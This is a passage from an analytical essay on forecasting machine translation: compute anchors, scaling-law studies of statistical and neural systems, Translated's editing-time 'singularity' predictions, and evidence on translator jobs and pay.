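If the price of computing falls steadily, a mistake in the anchor has a simple effect:

years of error = doubling time × log2(assumed anchor ÷ true anchor)

A tenfold error in the estimate of required computing power equals 3.3 doublings. That moves the forecast date by 5 years if hardware doubles every 18 months, or by 6.6 years if it doubles every 24 months. Moravec's choice between scaling by neurons and scaling by volume changed the estimate a hundredfold, which moved the forecast date by 10 to 13 years.

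A hundredfold error in the anchor shifts the forecast by only a decade or so, but anchors can be wrong by much more than that. The language models that matched professional translators in 2024 and 2025 were far larger than the Transformer of 2017. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest training runs of 2023 and 2024 took around 10^25 operations, several hundred thousand times as many as the Transformer's. Those runs taught the models a great deal besides translation, so 10^25 is not the amount needed for professional translation, but nobody has established how much less would be enough. If the anchor could be anywhere between 10^19 and 10^25 operations, the forecast dates span 30 to 40 years on hardware growth alone.

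Developers covered that distance in about seven years because they spent far more on each run. A forecaster in 2017 who knew the larger anchor but assumed that budgets would stay the same would have predicted professional-quality translation in the late 2040s or the 2050s. A forecaster therefore needs a good forecast of spending as well as a correct anchor, and translation was not the main reason for the spending.

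#### What forecasters could have known

In 1954 the only working translation program used about 60,000 operations per sentence, and Dostert considered the 701 "overdesigned". The 2017 network needs about eight billion operations for a twenty-word sentence, over 100,000 times as many. A forecaster who guessed this figure would still have missed the computation needed for training, because nobody had a program that learned to translate, and so there was no training run to measure. There was still none in 1971. The Texas consultants knew how their grammar programs used a computer, and those programs did not need a faster computer.

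The growth of computing power would have been much easier to predict than the amount translation needed. Suppose someone had told a forecaster in 1954 that a good neural translator would need a machine doing 7.6 × 10^13 operations per second. That is 38 billion times the 701's multiplication speed, or 35 doublings. At 18 to 24 months per doubling, the forecast would be between 2007 and 2024, and Google's machine of 2017 falls well inside that range. Hardware improved about as steadily as the method assumes, but no one in 1954 could have supplied the required speed.

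By 1990 a forecaster had somewhat more evidence. Brown and colleagues had shown that a program could learn to translate from examples, and that such a program was short of both computing power and text, so it was reasonable to expect improvement as both grew. The forecaster could have taken a date from Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which pointed to 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer. Professional quality arrived between those dates, so this would have been a good forecast, although a twenty-year range is wide and the reasoning compared translation to everything a brain does.

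A forecaster in 2010 had better evidence, because statistical systems were in daily use and researchers had measured how their scores rose with the amount of training text. The forecaster could use those measurements to estimate how much better statistical systems would get with ten times the data, but not to predict that neural networks would replace them within about six years, or how much computing the networks would need. Estimates of the brain's computing power still pointed to the 2020s, as they had in the 1990s, and nobody had yet measured anything about translation that could confirm or correct them.

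## Experiments on how quality grows with data and compute

Researchers can measure how much a translation program gains from more text or computing power by training the same kind of program many times, on growing amounts of text or at growing sizes, and scoring every version on the same test. The result is a scaling curve, which relates a system's quality or error to its data, size or compute. A forecaster can extend the curve to estimate how much ten times the text would improve translation. This is a sounder starting point than Moravec's comparison with the retina, because the curve measures translation itself.

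### A fixed gain for every doubling

In a statistical system, the translation model learns from sentences that people have already translated, while the language model needs only ordinary text in the target language, which is much easier to collect. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) tested how much adding ordinary text improves translation. The Google team, which included Franz Och, trained language models on up to two trillion words and stored as many as 300 billion word sequences. These models were tables of counts and had little in common with today's chatbots. To handle so much text, the team estimated probabilities with a crude method it named Stupid Backoff. As the amount of text grew, the quality of this method approached that of a standard, more refined one, so more text could partly make up for a worse method.

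Each doubling of the training text added about the same number of BLEU points. Turchi (2012), in *Learning to Translate*, found this across language pairs and systems, and Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, report that it held for both parallel and monolingual text. If each doubling adds one point, a gain of ten points takes about a thousand times as much text, and a gain of twenty points takes about a million times as much.

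In *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008) trained Moses, a free statistical system, on Spanish and English proceedings of the European Parliament. They drew ten random samples of the text at each of 20 sizes, up to 1.26 million sentence pairs, and trained a separate system on each sample, 200 in all. They scored the translations with NIST, a metric related to BLEU that gives more credit for rare word sequences. Scores rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly, to about 7.5.

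Next they had Moses translate sentences from its own training text, and the score jumped to about 11. Moses could store phrases of at most seven words and most of the sentences had more than 20, so it was not simply copying out whole stored translations. It could evidently produce much better translations if its training text contained the right phrases. (The line at 15 on their chart, labelled "Human Translation", is the score of the reference compared with itself, which no second translator would match.) They then added random errors of up to 100% to all of the system's probabilities, and the score fell by no more than about a tenth. The score depended on which phrases were on the list, and hardly at all on how precisely Moses had estimated their probabilities.

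That list grows slowly because of Zipf's law: a few words are very common and most are very rare. The next page will contain something new however much text a system has been trained on. Turchi and colleagues concluded that neither realistic amounts of extra text nor better statistics would help much. They recommended adding linguistic rules, or letting the system flag sentences for translation when its confidence was low. They also said that "radically different representations of language" might remove the limit.

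This was a good forecast for systems like Moses. Turchi repeated it in 2012, writing that the shape of the curve was unlikely to change without major changes in the modelling. Such a change came in 2014 with neural systems, which did not use the linguistic rules.

### Where neural systems took the lead

Koehn and Knowles compared both kinds of system on translation from English into Spanish. They first trained the systems on 1/1024 of their text, then doubled the amount ten times, up to 386 million English words with their Spanish translations. The table shows BLEU scores on news for three of the eleven sizes.

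| English words in the training text | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

When trained on the least text, the neural system produced useless translations. It turned a phrase about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. It overtook the statistical system at about 15 million words of training text. When trained on all the text, it also beat the score of 30.4 achieved by a statistical system with an extra language model built from two billion words.

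The statistical system gained about 0.9 points per doubling over the last four doublings. At that rate, it would have needed seven or eight times as much translated text to match the neural system's 31.1. Anyone who had compared the two methods only on small samples would have chosen the statistical system, which scored lower than the neural system on large ones.

In 1990, IBM already had three million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament, which almost certainly contained more than the fifteen million words at the crossing point. That point will differ between languages and kinds of text, but this comparison suggests that a shortage of text alone did not hold back neural translation after 1990.

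### Fitting a power law

Curves for neural systems usually take the form of a power law:

error = a × D^(−b) + c

D is the amount of training text, but the same formula works with the number of parameters or the amount of compute in its place. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets its steepness. The last term, c, is the irreducible error, which no amount of text removes. Part of it exists because most sentences have several good translations, and no program can predict with certainty which one the human translator chose.

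The statistical scores in the table can serve as an example. Take the error to be 100 minus BLEU, and ignore c:

1. When the text grows 64-fold, from 0.4 to 24.1 million words, the error falls from 83.6 to 75.3.
2. The exponent is therefore b = log(83.6 ÷ 75.3) ÷ log(64) = 0.0251.
3. The full collection is another 16 times larger, so the predicted error is 75.3 × 16^(−0.0251) = 70.2, which is a BLEU score of 29.8.

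The actual score was 28.4, so the prediction was 1.4 points too high. It overstated the gain by more than a third (5.1 points instead of 3.7).

For the neural system, the same steps predict 38.4, but the real score was 31.1. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) divides a learning curve into three regions. With very little text, a system does hardly better than guessing. With more text, its error follows a power law, and finally it levels off at the irreducible error. At 0.4 million words the neural system was still close to guessing, so a line drawn from that point is much too steep. A forecaster with only two points cannot detect this.

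### What the controlled experiments found

Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu used roughly 50 years of graphics-processor time on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For German to English, they chose the best network size for each amount of text and measured how often it mispredicted the next word fragment. The error fell as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of about 0.128, whereas theory had suggested 0.5. Halving the error takes four times as much text with an exponent of 0.5 and about 225 times as much with 0.128. The 0.128 figure is a projection, because the measured error drifted off the trend with the largest amounts of text.

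They also found that better network designs moved the curve down without making it steeper. If that is generally true, a new design has the same effect as multiplying the training text by a fixed amount. They tested only one basic design for translation, so most of the evidence came from language modelling and speech. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports something similar for networks that handle several languages. Changing the weight each language pair got in training changed the curve's multiplier but not its exponent. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), however, calls it unclear how many improvements in design and data quality make systems learn faster from additional text. The rule did not cover the switch from statistical to neural translation, because the neural system gained more from each doubling of the training text throughout the range.

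Two studies in 2021 looked at size. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, worked at Google and had 2.2 billion English–German sentence pairs, enough that text would not run short. A translation network of this kind has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. They deepened one part at a time and fitted this formula:

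loss = a × (encoder size)^(−p) × (decoder size)^(−q) + c

Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each successive word fragment of the human translation, so lower is better. On every test q was larger than p, which means enlarging the decoder reduced loss more than enlarging the encoder. The same formula, without refitting, was then used to predict the loss of networks in which both parts grew together, up to more than three billion parameters. The predictions accounted for 99.8% of the variation, even though some of these networks were larger than any used for the fit. No other translation forecast discussed so far comes close to this accuracy, although this one predicted loss rather than translation quality.

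Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, used much smaller networks, with 0.4 to 56 million parameters, and varied the text as well. They translated German, Russian and Chinese into English and fitted a formula that Jared Kaplan and others had proposed for general language models:

loss = [(Nc ÷ N)^(αN ÷ αD) + Dc ÷ D]^αD

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The other four terms are constants to fit. If the network is large enough that only the text matters, the loss falls as D^(−αD). Their estimates of αD ran from 0.35 to 0.43, so doubling the text cuts the loss by 22 to 26% in this case. If text is plentiful enough that only the network's size matters, the loss falls as N^(−αN). Their estimates of αN ran from 0.11 to 0.13, so doubling the network then cuts the loss by only 7 to 9%. When they refitted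 the formula on an eighth of the text or less, the exponents barely changed.

They also found that BLEU rises exponentially as loss falls, and used this to work out what improvements would cost. For Tagalog and Swahili, they estimated that spending $60,000 on new translations would roughly double the training text and raise BLEU by 10 to 15 points. They warn that the relation is noisy for such small collections and suggest buying text in batches and revising the forecast after each one. A sponsor could hold a research group to a prediction this specific, unlike Dostert's forecast about "important functional areas".

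Extending these lines too far is risky. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, notes that many studies of deep networks judge the fit of a power law by eye and do not test other formulas. It describes the power law as only a good candidate.

Machine-translated training text also has limits. Ghorbani and colleagues used a network of 380 million parameters to translate German text into English, producing another 2.2 billion training pairs. Networks trained on these pairs improved with size only up to about 400 million parameters. They suspect that the network that did the translating caused this limit, but they did not test this.

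### A projection of what better scores would cost

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, used a curve to forecast costs. They collected scores and hardware details from published papers rather than running experiments. Their English-to-French data covered 13 systems, all tested on the 2014 WMT news set. They treated 100 minus BLEU as the error rate and estimated how it fell with training compute. A power law and an exponential formula fitted about equally well, so they published both projections.

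| Error rate | BLEU | Power law: operations | Power law: cost | Exponential: operations | Exponential: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.4% (best in 2020) | 45.6 | 10^21 | $10^4 | 10^21 | $10^4 |
| 30% | 70 | 10^32 | $10^15 | 10^39 | $10^22 |
| 10% | 90 | 10^52 | $10^35 | 10^116 | $10^100 |

The cheapest improvement in the table would cost roughly ten times the world's annual economic output. Thompson and colleagues meant the figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay such sums.

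Part of their case was theoretical:

1. Deep networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow in step with the number of examples.
2. Training cost is proportional to parameters multiplied by examples, so it grows with the square of the number of examples.
3. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.
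4. Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times as much compute, the fourth power of two.

In practice the relation looked far worse. For translation they estimated something around the 50th power instead of the fourth.

They also explained why researchers put up with such inefficient methods. In a simulation, only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model restricted to those 10 learned as much from 15 examples as a model using all 1,000 did from 1,500. A standard technique for discouraging needless complexity cut the 1,500 examples to 175 but saved much less computing. The restricted model needs little computing, but it stops improving if the expert who chose the factors left one out, a weakness that hand-written translation rules also had.

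They also pointed out that the compute behind leading systems had grown about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, mostly because developers ran more machines for longer, so costs rose almost as fast as compute. They concluded that the limits would "soon be constraining" and that progress would stall without much more efficient methods.

#### Comparison with what happened

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs took around 10^25 operations by 2024, which is ten thousand times the starting point in the table but still ten million times short of the first target. On the fitted power law, that increase would raise the BLEU score from 45.6 to about 56. A reader in 2020 would have expected a useful but unexciting improvement. Instead, programs matched or beat commissioned professionals in many language pairs in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 results did not include English–French, but that pair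 has so much translated text that it is unlikely to be an exception.

Thompson and colleagues may well be right that current methods could not affordably reach a BLEU score of 70 or 90, but good translation does not require such a score. They note that even a human translator may not get a perfect score, and crowd workers rated Microsoft's 2018 system as highly as a professional translator, though its BLEU score was far below 70. Their broader warning that costs would soon stop progress has proved less accurate, because developers were willing to spend far more than they had in 2020.

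Several weaknesses were visible from the start. The thirteen published systems differed in design, training text and tuning as well as in compute. For English to German, where the systems had all used similar amounts of compute, the paper reported no reliable relation between compute and quality. Even for English to French, its regression statistics imply that reaching the first target would take between about 10^7 and 10^30 times the compute of 2020, at 95% confidence.

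Their formula also had no term for irreducible error, although BLEU penalises good wordings that differ from the reference. If that penalty puts a score of 90 permanently out of reach, the $10^35 figure reflects a limit of the test rather than the difficulty of translation.

### From a score to a milestone

A forecaster who has predicted a loss still needs to know what readers will think of the translations. Ghorbani and colleagues checked the first step, from loss to BLEU, and found that the relationship depended on the test set. Some sets started with German text that people had translated into English, and the networks had to translate it back. On these, loss and BLEU improved together. Other sets started with text originally written in English, as a real user would. On these, loss kept improving as the networks grew, but BLEU got worse beyond a certain size. BLEURT, a learned metric,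 showed the same pattern.

They suggest that a network needs less capacity to predict translated text because such text is simpler. They estimate that making their baseline network 2.5 times larger would remove nearly all the avoidable loss on the tests that started with ordinary source text, while the other tests would require making it 11 times larger. On the tests with ordinary source text, they wrote, "there is no benefit in increasing the model size" beyond a few hundred million parameters.

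That kind of test is more realistic. But both BLEU and BLEURT compare the output with a human reference translation, so only human judges could have settled whether the larger networks had really stopped improving.

A curve measured on one kind of text is also a poor guide to quality on another. Koehn and Knowles trained a neural system on medical documents that scored 39.4 BLEU on medical text and 3.9 on law. Another, trained on translations of the Koran, turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls". Someone reading that output for the gist would have no hint that it was wrong. Gordon and colleagues warn that a high BLEU score does not mean "solving translation" for a language pair, particularly when the test text comes from a narrow field.

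To predict the year of document parity, a forecaster would also have needed a curve relating loss or BLEU to professional translators' judgements of whole texts, which none of these studies measured. Their curves were still useful to a developer deciding whether to buy more text or train a larger network.

### How general language models overtook translation systems

The next new method, general language models, came from outside translation research. These models train mostly on text without translations, and they took most of the first places at WMT in 2024 and 2025.

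Nobody could have predicted this from the translation curves. In the formula that Gordon and colleagues fitted, D is the amount of translated text, so no value of D describes a model that learned mainly from untranslated text. If anything, the experiments at Google suggested that larger networks would do little better on realistic tests. Those networks were also small by later standards. Training takes very roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment, so the largest of them took about 5 × 10^21 operations to train, or one two-thousandth of the biggest runs of 2023 and 2024.

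Curves for language models were more helpful. By 2020 Kaplan and others had shown that the loss of a general model falls as a power law with training text, model size and compute. A forecaster could conclude that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, but not when they would translate well. The best early clue was in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which reported that translation scores rose with model size, although the training text was overwhelmingly English. A forecaster who extended that trend could reasonably have expected general models to catch up eventually. The trend would not have shown that they would surpass professional translators, for the same reason that earlier BLEU scores had not.

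By 2025 translation had become a small part of the study of scaling. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, cites both translation studies of 2021 among work on board games, data filtering and reinforcement learning. The companies whose models led WMT in 2025 and 2026 have not published the models' sizes or training compute, so outsiders can't plot quality against either. Older tests have also become too easy to show the effect of compute, because the best systems' scores are so close together that even a large increase in compute can appear to make almost no difference.

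Developers can now also use extra compute during translation, by producing many versions of a text and picking one. The formulas of 2017 and 2021 have no term for this. The benefit depends on how well a program can identify the best version, and the metrics that Kanojia and colleagues used for this in 2026 agreed with human preferences only slightly more often than chance. With metrics this unreliable, adding candidates may raise the scores much more than it improves the translation.

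## Evidence from working translators

Scaling curves predict scores, but a translation agency needs to know how many hours better output will save. Since 2011, Translated, a company in Rome that sells both human and machine translation, has tracked how long its freelancers take to correct machine output. They work in Matecat, an editing program that records the time spent on each sentence. In 2022 the company predicted when correcting a machine's translation would take no longer than checking a colleague's, almost entirely by extrapolating the trend in these times.

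### Seconds per word

Translated measures time to edit, which is the number of seconds a translator spends checking and correcting a passage divided by the number of words in the source. A 25-word sentence that takes 50 seconds scores 2. The company's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes records of more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The company kept only jobs into six languages with plenty of data (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). It dropped sentences that nobody had edited and those that took more than ten seconds a word, which suggested an interruption.

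In 2015 the average was about 3.5 seconds a word, and by the end of 2022 it was about 2, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). Checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes takes about 1 second a word. The company named the point at which machine output takes no longer than that "singularity", a word that usually means machines surpassing people in general. The forecast is simple arithmetic:

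1. Editing time fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year.
2. It had 1 more second to fall, which at that rate takes 1 ÷ 0.21 = 4.7 years.
3. Counting from the end of 2022, it reaches 1 second in 2027.

*Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, a report in the trade magazine MultiLingual, gives 2027 or 2028 as the date when machine translation will reach that level. It also puts the yearly fall in editing time per word at a little more than a tenth of a second, but at that rate it would take nearly ten years.

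A straight line is one way to extend the series. If editing time fell by a constant percentage instead, the same two figures imply a fall of 7.7% a year, and it would reach 1 second in about 2031. If the gap above 1 second shrank by a constant percentage, it would never close, and editing time would still be 1.1 seconds in about 2040. The company had measurements for the years in between and found them "surprisingly linear", which favoured the straight line up to 2022. But the line can't continue for long, because it would reach zero in about 2032, and reading a sentence to check it takes time.

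Translated explained the straight line by saying that each further gain requires exponentially more resources, and that developers had been supplying them. It cited computing power that doubled every two years, a 6.2% yearly increase in the number of words people translate, and a 44-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2019. Computing power and efficiency together would give about 500 times as much effective compute over seven years. The date is still not a compute-anchored forecast, because the company never estimated how much compute the last second would need and would have named the same year without considering computing power.

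### What editing time measures

Because the average excludes unedited sentences, it could stop falling while a program was still getting better. As the program improves, more of its sentences need no changes and drop out of the average, leaving the harder ones. It is also hard to see how the average could ever reach 1 second, the time for a translation that needs no editing.

Editing time also depends on the translators. The company chose them with a ranking system, let them pick their own translation engine, and improved Matecat over the years. It considers the effects of Matecat and of changes in translators' accuracy negligible, because the time spent checking perfect translations and the number of errors in the finished work both stayed stable. But if agencies pay less per word, translators have reason to hurry, and a client may not notice any drop in quality for some time.

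*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021), an independent experiment, found a much weaker link between quality and time. Fifteen professionals worked on the same English news, legal, audit and technical texts, putting them into Czech. Each received a mixture of output from 13 machine systems, existing human translations, and passages with no translation, without knowing which translations were human.

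| What the translator started from | Seconds per word |
|---|---|
| Human translation | 3.17 |
| Fastest machine system to correct | 4.10 |
| English text only | 6.00 |
| Slowest machine system to correct | 8.25 |

Translators took 5.13 seconds a word to correct output from the system with the lowest BLEU score, 25, and 8.01 seconds a word for one that scored 37. Overall, starting from machine output was not significantly faster than translating from scratch. With so few translators, one slow person could change a system's average, so the ranking of individual systems means little. But editing the human translations took more than three times as long as Translated's figure of 1 second a word, partly because the translators made changes to them. The point where a falling line of editing times crosses the human level therefore depends on how that level is measured.

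In a second round, other professionals reviewed the texts, including some that nobody had edited. They spent 3.96 seconds a word on raw output from one machine system and 5.31 on an unedited human translation. By editing time alone, that system had already overtaken the human in 2021. But the reviewers marked its errors as more serious, with an average severity of 0.83 per sentence compared with 0.59 for the human translation. Editing time can therefore be a misleading measure of quality, because people can read fluent text quickly even when it is wrong.

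Larger differences between systems do affect how long translators take. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 freelancers to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Those working alone took 601 seconds per text on average, and those with a model took 414, or 31% less. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the translation's grade by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

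Merali measured how compute relates to human work, which the studies of BLEU and loss did not. If Merali's linear trend holds, halving translation time would take more than ten thousand times the compute. The models also differed in design and training text, so some of the gain attributed to compute may come from other improvements. People who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while those who had been fast saved 4.9%. Translated's figures come from translators it selected for high performance, who probably resemble the fast group and have less time left to save.

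### How the target date moved

The company has changed its date several times since 2022.

| Stated | Expected date | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | About 2027 | Straight line through editing times |
| January 2023 | Before 2030, for the top ten languages | The same line |
| November 2024 | 2025 | Early tests of the next model |
| February 2025 | End of 2025 | Early tests of the next model |
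| December 2025 | Early 2030s | Editing times that had stopped falling steadily |

Translated gave the 2025 date when it announced a new translation model, Lara. *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) says the company expected Lara's successor to reach singularity the following year. In *Translator aims for singularity*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, P.Sold quotes the chief executive, Marco Trombetti, as promising one second per word "next year". Three months later, Translated (2025) gave the end of 2025 as the date. Translated's *The Power of Languages* says the company planned to use 20 million hours of graphics-processor time that year, about 17 times what it had used to train Lara.

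By then the company was relying on a count of errors per thousand words. Trombetti gave figures of 2.5 for Lara, 4.6 for an average translator and 1 for a perfect one. These are hard to reconcile with other figures from the company. In 2022 it had reported about 10 errors per thousand words in machine output that a top translator had already corrected. That is more than twice the 2024 figure for an average translator, so the texts or the counting rules must have changed. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* reports a separate test on business texts, in which at least two of three reviewers judged 65% of Lara's sentences fit for professional use. At 2.5 errors per thousand words, only about 5% of twenty-word sentences would contain an error. Either business texts are much harder than the chats and reviews used for counting errors, or professionals reject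 many sentences in which they would mark no mistakes.

The 2025 target was missed. In a talk on 4 December 2025, Trombetti said that progress had slowed for the first time since 2010 and that singularity would come in the early 2030s, according to *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, a report by the conference's organiser, Scaleway. He blamed the design of current language models rather than a lack of data or compute. Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today’s AI* (2025) also says that improvements were slowing "even as models grow larger and more expensive". The 2022 forecast has not quite come due, but the company that made it now expects to miss it by several years.

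Translated has a commercial interest in these dates, since a date one year away helps to sell a new model. The later talk also promoted DVPS, a model the company is developing to overcome the limits Trombetti described. Still, it is awkward for any seller to admit a slowdown a year after promising success, so the admission is more believable than the promises were. Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, an undated page on its website, still describes a linear decline.

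The company's latest evidence suggests the opposite. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), published in July, reports the largest improvement in quality between any two versions of Lara, based on blind ratings. It gives no editing time and no new date for singularity, so outsiders can't tell whether the old trend has resumed. Translated's *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) advises buyers to ask "what the speaker's business model rewards them for saying", and to apply the same test to the company's own results.

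### Forecasts for a whole occupation

Economists estimate whether a job can be automated by dividing it into tasks or abilities, judging which of them a computer could handle, and combining the judgements. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University did this for 702 American occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical program to extend the labels to the rest, based on government ratings of how much each job requires dexterity, creativity and social skill. Their widely quoted result was that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They gave interpreters and translators a 38% probability of automation, which put them in the medium-risk group.

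One outcome can't show whether a probability of 38% was right. The estimate also concerned what computers would be able to do, and Frey and Osborne did not try to predict how many people would lose their jobs. The estimate implied that computers would probably not gain this ability, but about eleven years later programs matched commissioned professionals at written translation in many language pairs. That result doesn't cover interpreters, whom the American statistics put in the same category as translators.

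Tyna Eloundou and colleagues applied a narrower definition to language models in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if access to a model, or to software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. Merali reports that translators ranked as the most exposed occupation or close to it, depending on the version of the measure. Merali's own experiment provides a partial check. The average time saving was 31%, less than the required half, but that average included small models, and the larger ones saved more. The ranking looks sensible, but it includes no forecast of when translators will be affected, or of whether a translator who works twice as fast will get twice as many jobs or share the work with fewer colleagues.

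#### The official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a ten-year projection of the number of jobs in each occupation and revises it regularly. The trade publication Slator reported that the Bureau expected jobs for interpreters and translators to grow more than twice as fast as employment in general from 2016 to 2026. The careers publisher Vault gives the growth rate for 2023 to 2033, and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* gives the national figures for 2024 to 2034. The newest numbers come from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*.

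| Period | Jobs at the start | Jobs expected at the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2026 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 18% |
| 2023–2033 | 78,300 | About 80,000 | 2% |
| 2024–2034 | 75,300 | 76,600 | 2% |
| 2025–2035 | 73,900 | 75,400 | 2% |

The first projection was fairly accurate for seven years. Steady growth from 68,200 to 80,300 would have meant about 76,700 jobs in 2023, and the Bureau counted 78,300. The number then fell by 4,400 over the next two years, leaving it about 5,000 below the projected path in 2025. Reaching 80,300 in 2026 would require 6,400 new jobs in one year.

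The fall began soon after ChatGPT became available and continued as language models caught up with professionals. AI is a plausible cause, but two years of estimates can't establish that, especially since the Bureau's figures come from surveys and can shift when it updates its methods. The later projections are harder to defend because each starts from a lower number than the one before and still shows slow growth, with no explanation of why the decline should stop.

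The Bureau says, in wording that has hardly changed since the 2023 edition, that many of these jobs cannot be fully automated because a program's translation is usually still worse than a person's. By 2025, that claim about quality was already doubtful for news and ordinary prose in widely translated languages. The Bureau's other reasons are stronger because they concern interpreters. It expects demand for sign-language interpreting to grow as deaf people make more use of video relay services, and it expects the military to keep needing interpreters and translators.

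### Jobs, rates and workload

Job counts alone can't show how many translators there would have been without machine translation. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, estimated the difference by comparing American local labour markets after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. Translator employment did worse in areas where more people took up the app. In an article for Convoco, they estimated that there were about 28,000 fewer translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 than they would have expected. That is more than a third of the jobs the Bureau counted in 2023, but it could have happened with hardly any layoffs, because an employer who decides not to hire a translator reduces the total as much as one who lays a translator off.

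The places that took up Google Translate may have differed in other ways that affected translators, such as in how many immigrants or exporters they had. To account for this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences use of the app but should affect translators only through that use. They also ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation where it should find no effect. Both checks supported the result. Demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German also fell in jobs outside translation, which suggests that employers were using the app in place of bilingual staff.

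For a long time the losses were easy to miss. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the mass job losses translators had been expecting since Google Translate launched in 2006 had not arrived. That report can be consistent with evidence of lost jobs, because total employment was still close to its highest level but was growing more slowly than it would have otherwise.

Conditions for translators had worsened by 2026. The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' share of American employment had fallen by almost 20% from its peak. New translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The employment data leave out freelancers, who do much of the world's written translation and make up nearly all of the translators on those marketplaces.

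Freelancers' rates fell as agencies began paying them to correct translations instead of writing them. A Czech subtitler told the newsletter that one agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, reported cuts of about 50% per word. To earn the same hourly pay, the subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast and the other translator twice as fast. The freelancers in Merali's experiment worked about 1.45 times as fast with a language model, and the Czech professionals in the 2021 study hardly gained any speed. Subtitles, contracts and short test passages are different kinds of work, but cuts of this size were probably much larger than the time savings of most translators.

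Several translators also found correcting machine output more tiring than translating, because they had to compare two texts closely while working faster. Many experienced translators refused the work, and less skilled people replaced them. If this is common, editing times from before and after the change come from different workforces.

Official pay figures look much better. The median for interpreters and translators was $60,170 in May 2025, 18% above the median for all occupations, down from 25% above in 2016. Slator gives medians of $57,090 for 2023 and $59,940 for 2024, so pay rose by 5% from 2023 to 2024 but by only 0.4% from 2024 to 2025. These figures exclude the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs and whose rates agencies cut. The Financial Times says that typical wages in the occupation are now below the average for the whole economy, which seems to contradict the official figures.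 The most likely explanation is that it compared them with a mean, which high earners pull up.

Translated (2022) reports that its policy of also paying its freelancers for words the machine had processed raised their earnings by 25% on average. The subtitling agencies did not pay for the machine's share of the work, so a translator's earnings depend on the company's pay policy as well as on editing time.

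### Quality, use and replacement

Forecasters have often treated three predictions as one, although their dates are decades apart: that machines will translate as well as people, that people will use machines to translate, and that machines will replace translators.

| | First clear signs | Large change | Position in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1960s, gist for specialists | 2024–2025, equal to commissioned professionals in many language pairs | Unproven for law, medicine and published novels |
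| Use | 1960s, raw output for scientists | Late 1990s for the public, 2010s for most agencies | Routine, often with a human editor |
| Replacement | After 2010, fewer new jobs | 2023–2025, falling number of jobs | 73,900 American jobs remain |

Machine translation began to reduce demand for translators more than ten years before it could match their work. In 2010 a shop or local office that would never have printed Google's output in a contract could use it to answer an email, and this removed some of the demand. A forecaster who expected no effect on jobs until machines reached professional quality would have predicted that effect far too late.

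Good machine translation has not yet eliminated the occupation. Courts and hospitals still need interpreters in the room. Many translators also know a specialised market. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* describes an outdoor-sports expert who understands how a mountain-bike fork works. Someone also has to be accountable for mistakes in a contract, which is partly why agencies kept editors after machine output became good. But the Financial Times reports that more companies are now dropping editors too.

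In 2022 Translated said that machines "won't ever replace humans" and forecast that reaching singularity would increase requests for professional translation tenfold, because cheap machine translation would lead companies to publish in more languages and then pay people to polish the important parts. It repeated the tenfold figure in 2025. By the company's own measure, machine translation has not yet reached singularity, so the forecast is formally untested. The mechanism does exist, since American translation revenue grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021, but that is only about 10% in nine years. Since then the number of jobs has fallen while machine output has improved, whereas the forecast implies that jobs should have increased along the way.

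## Compute-anchored forecasts of advanced AI

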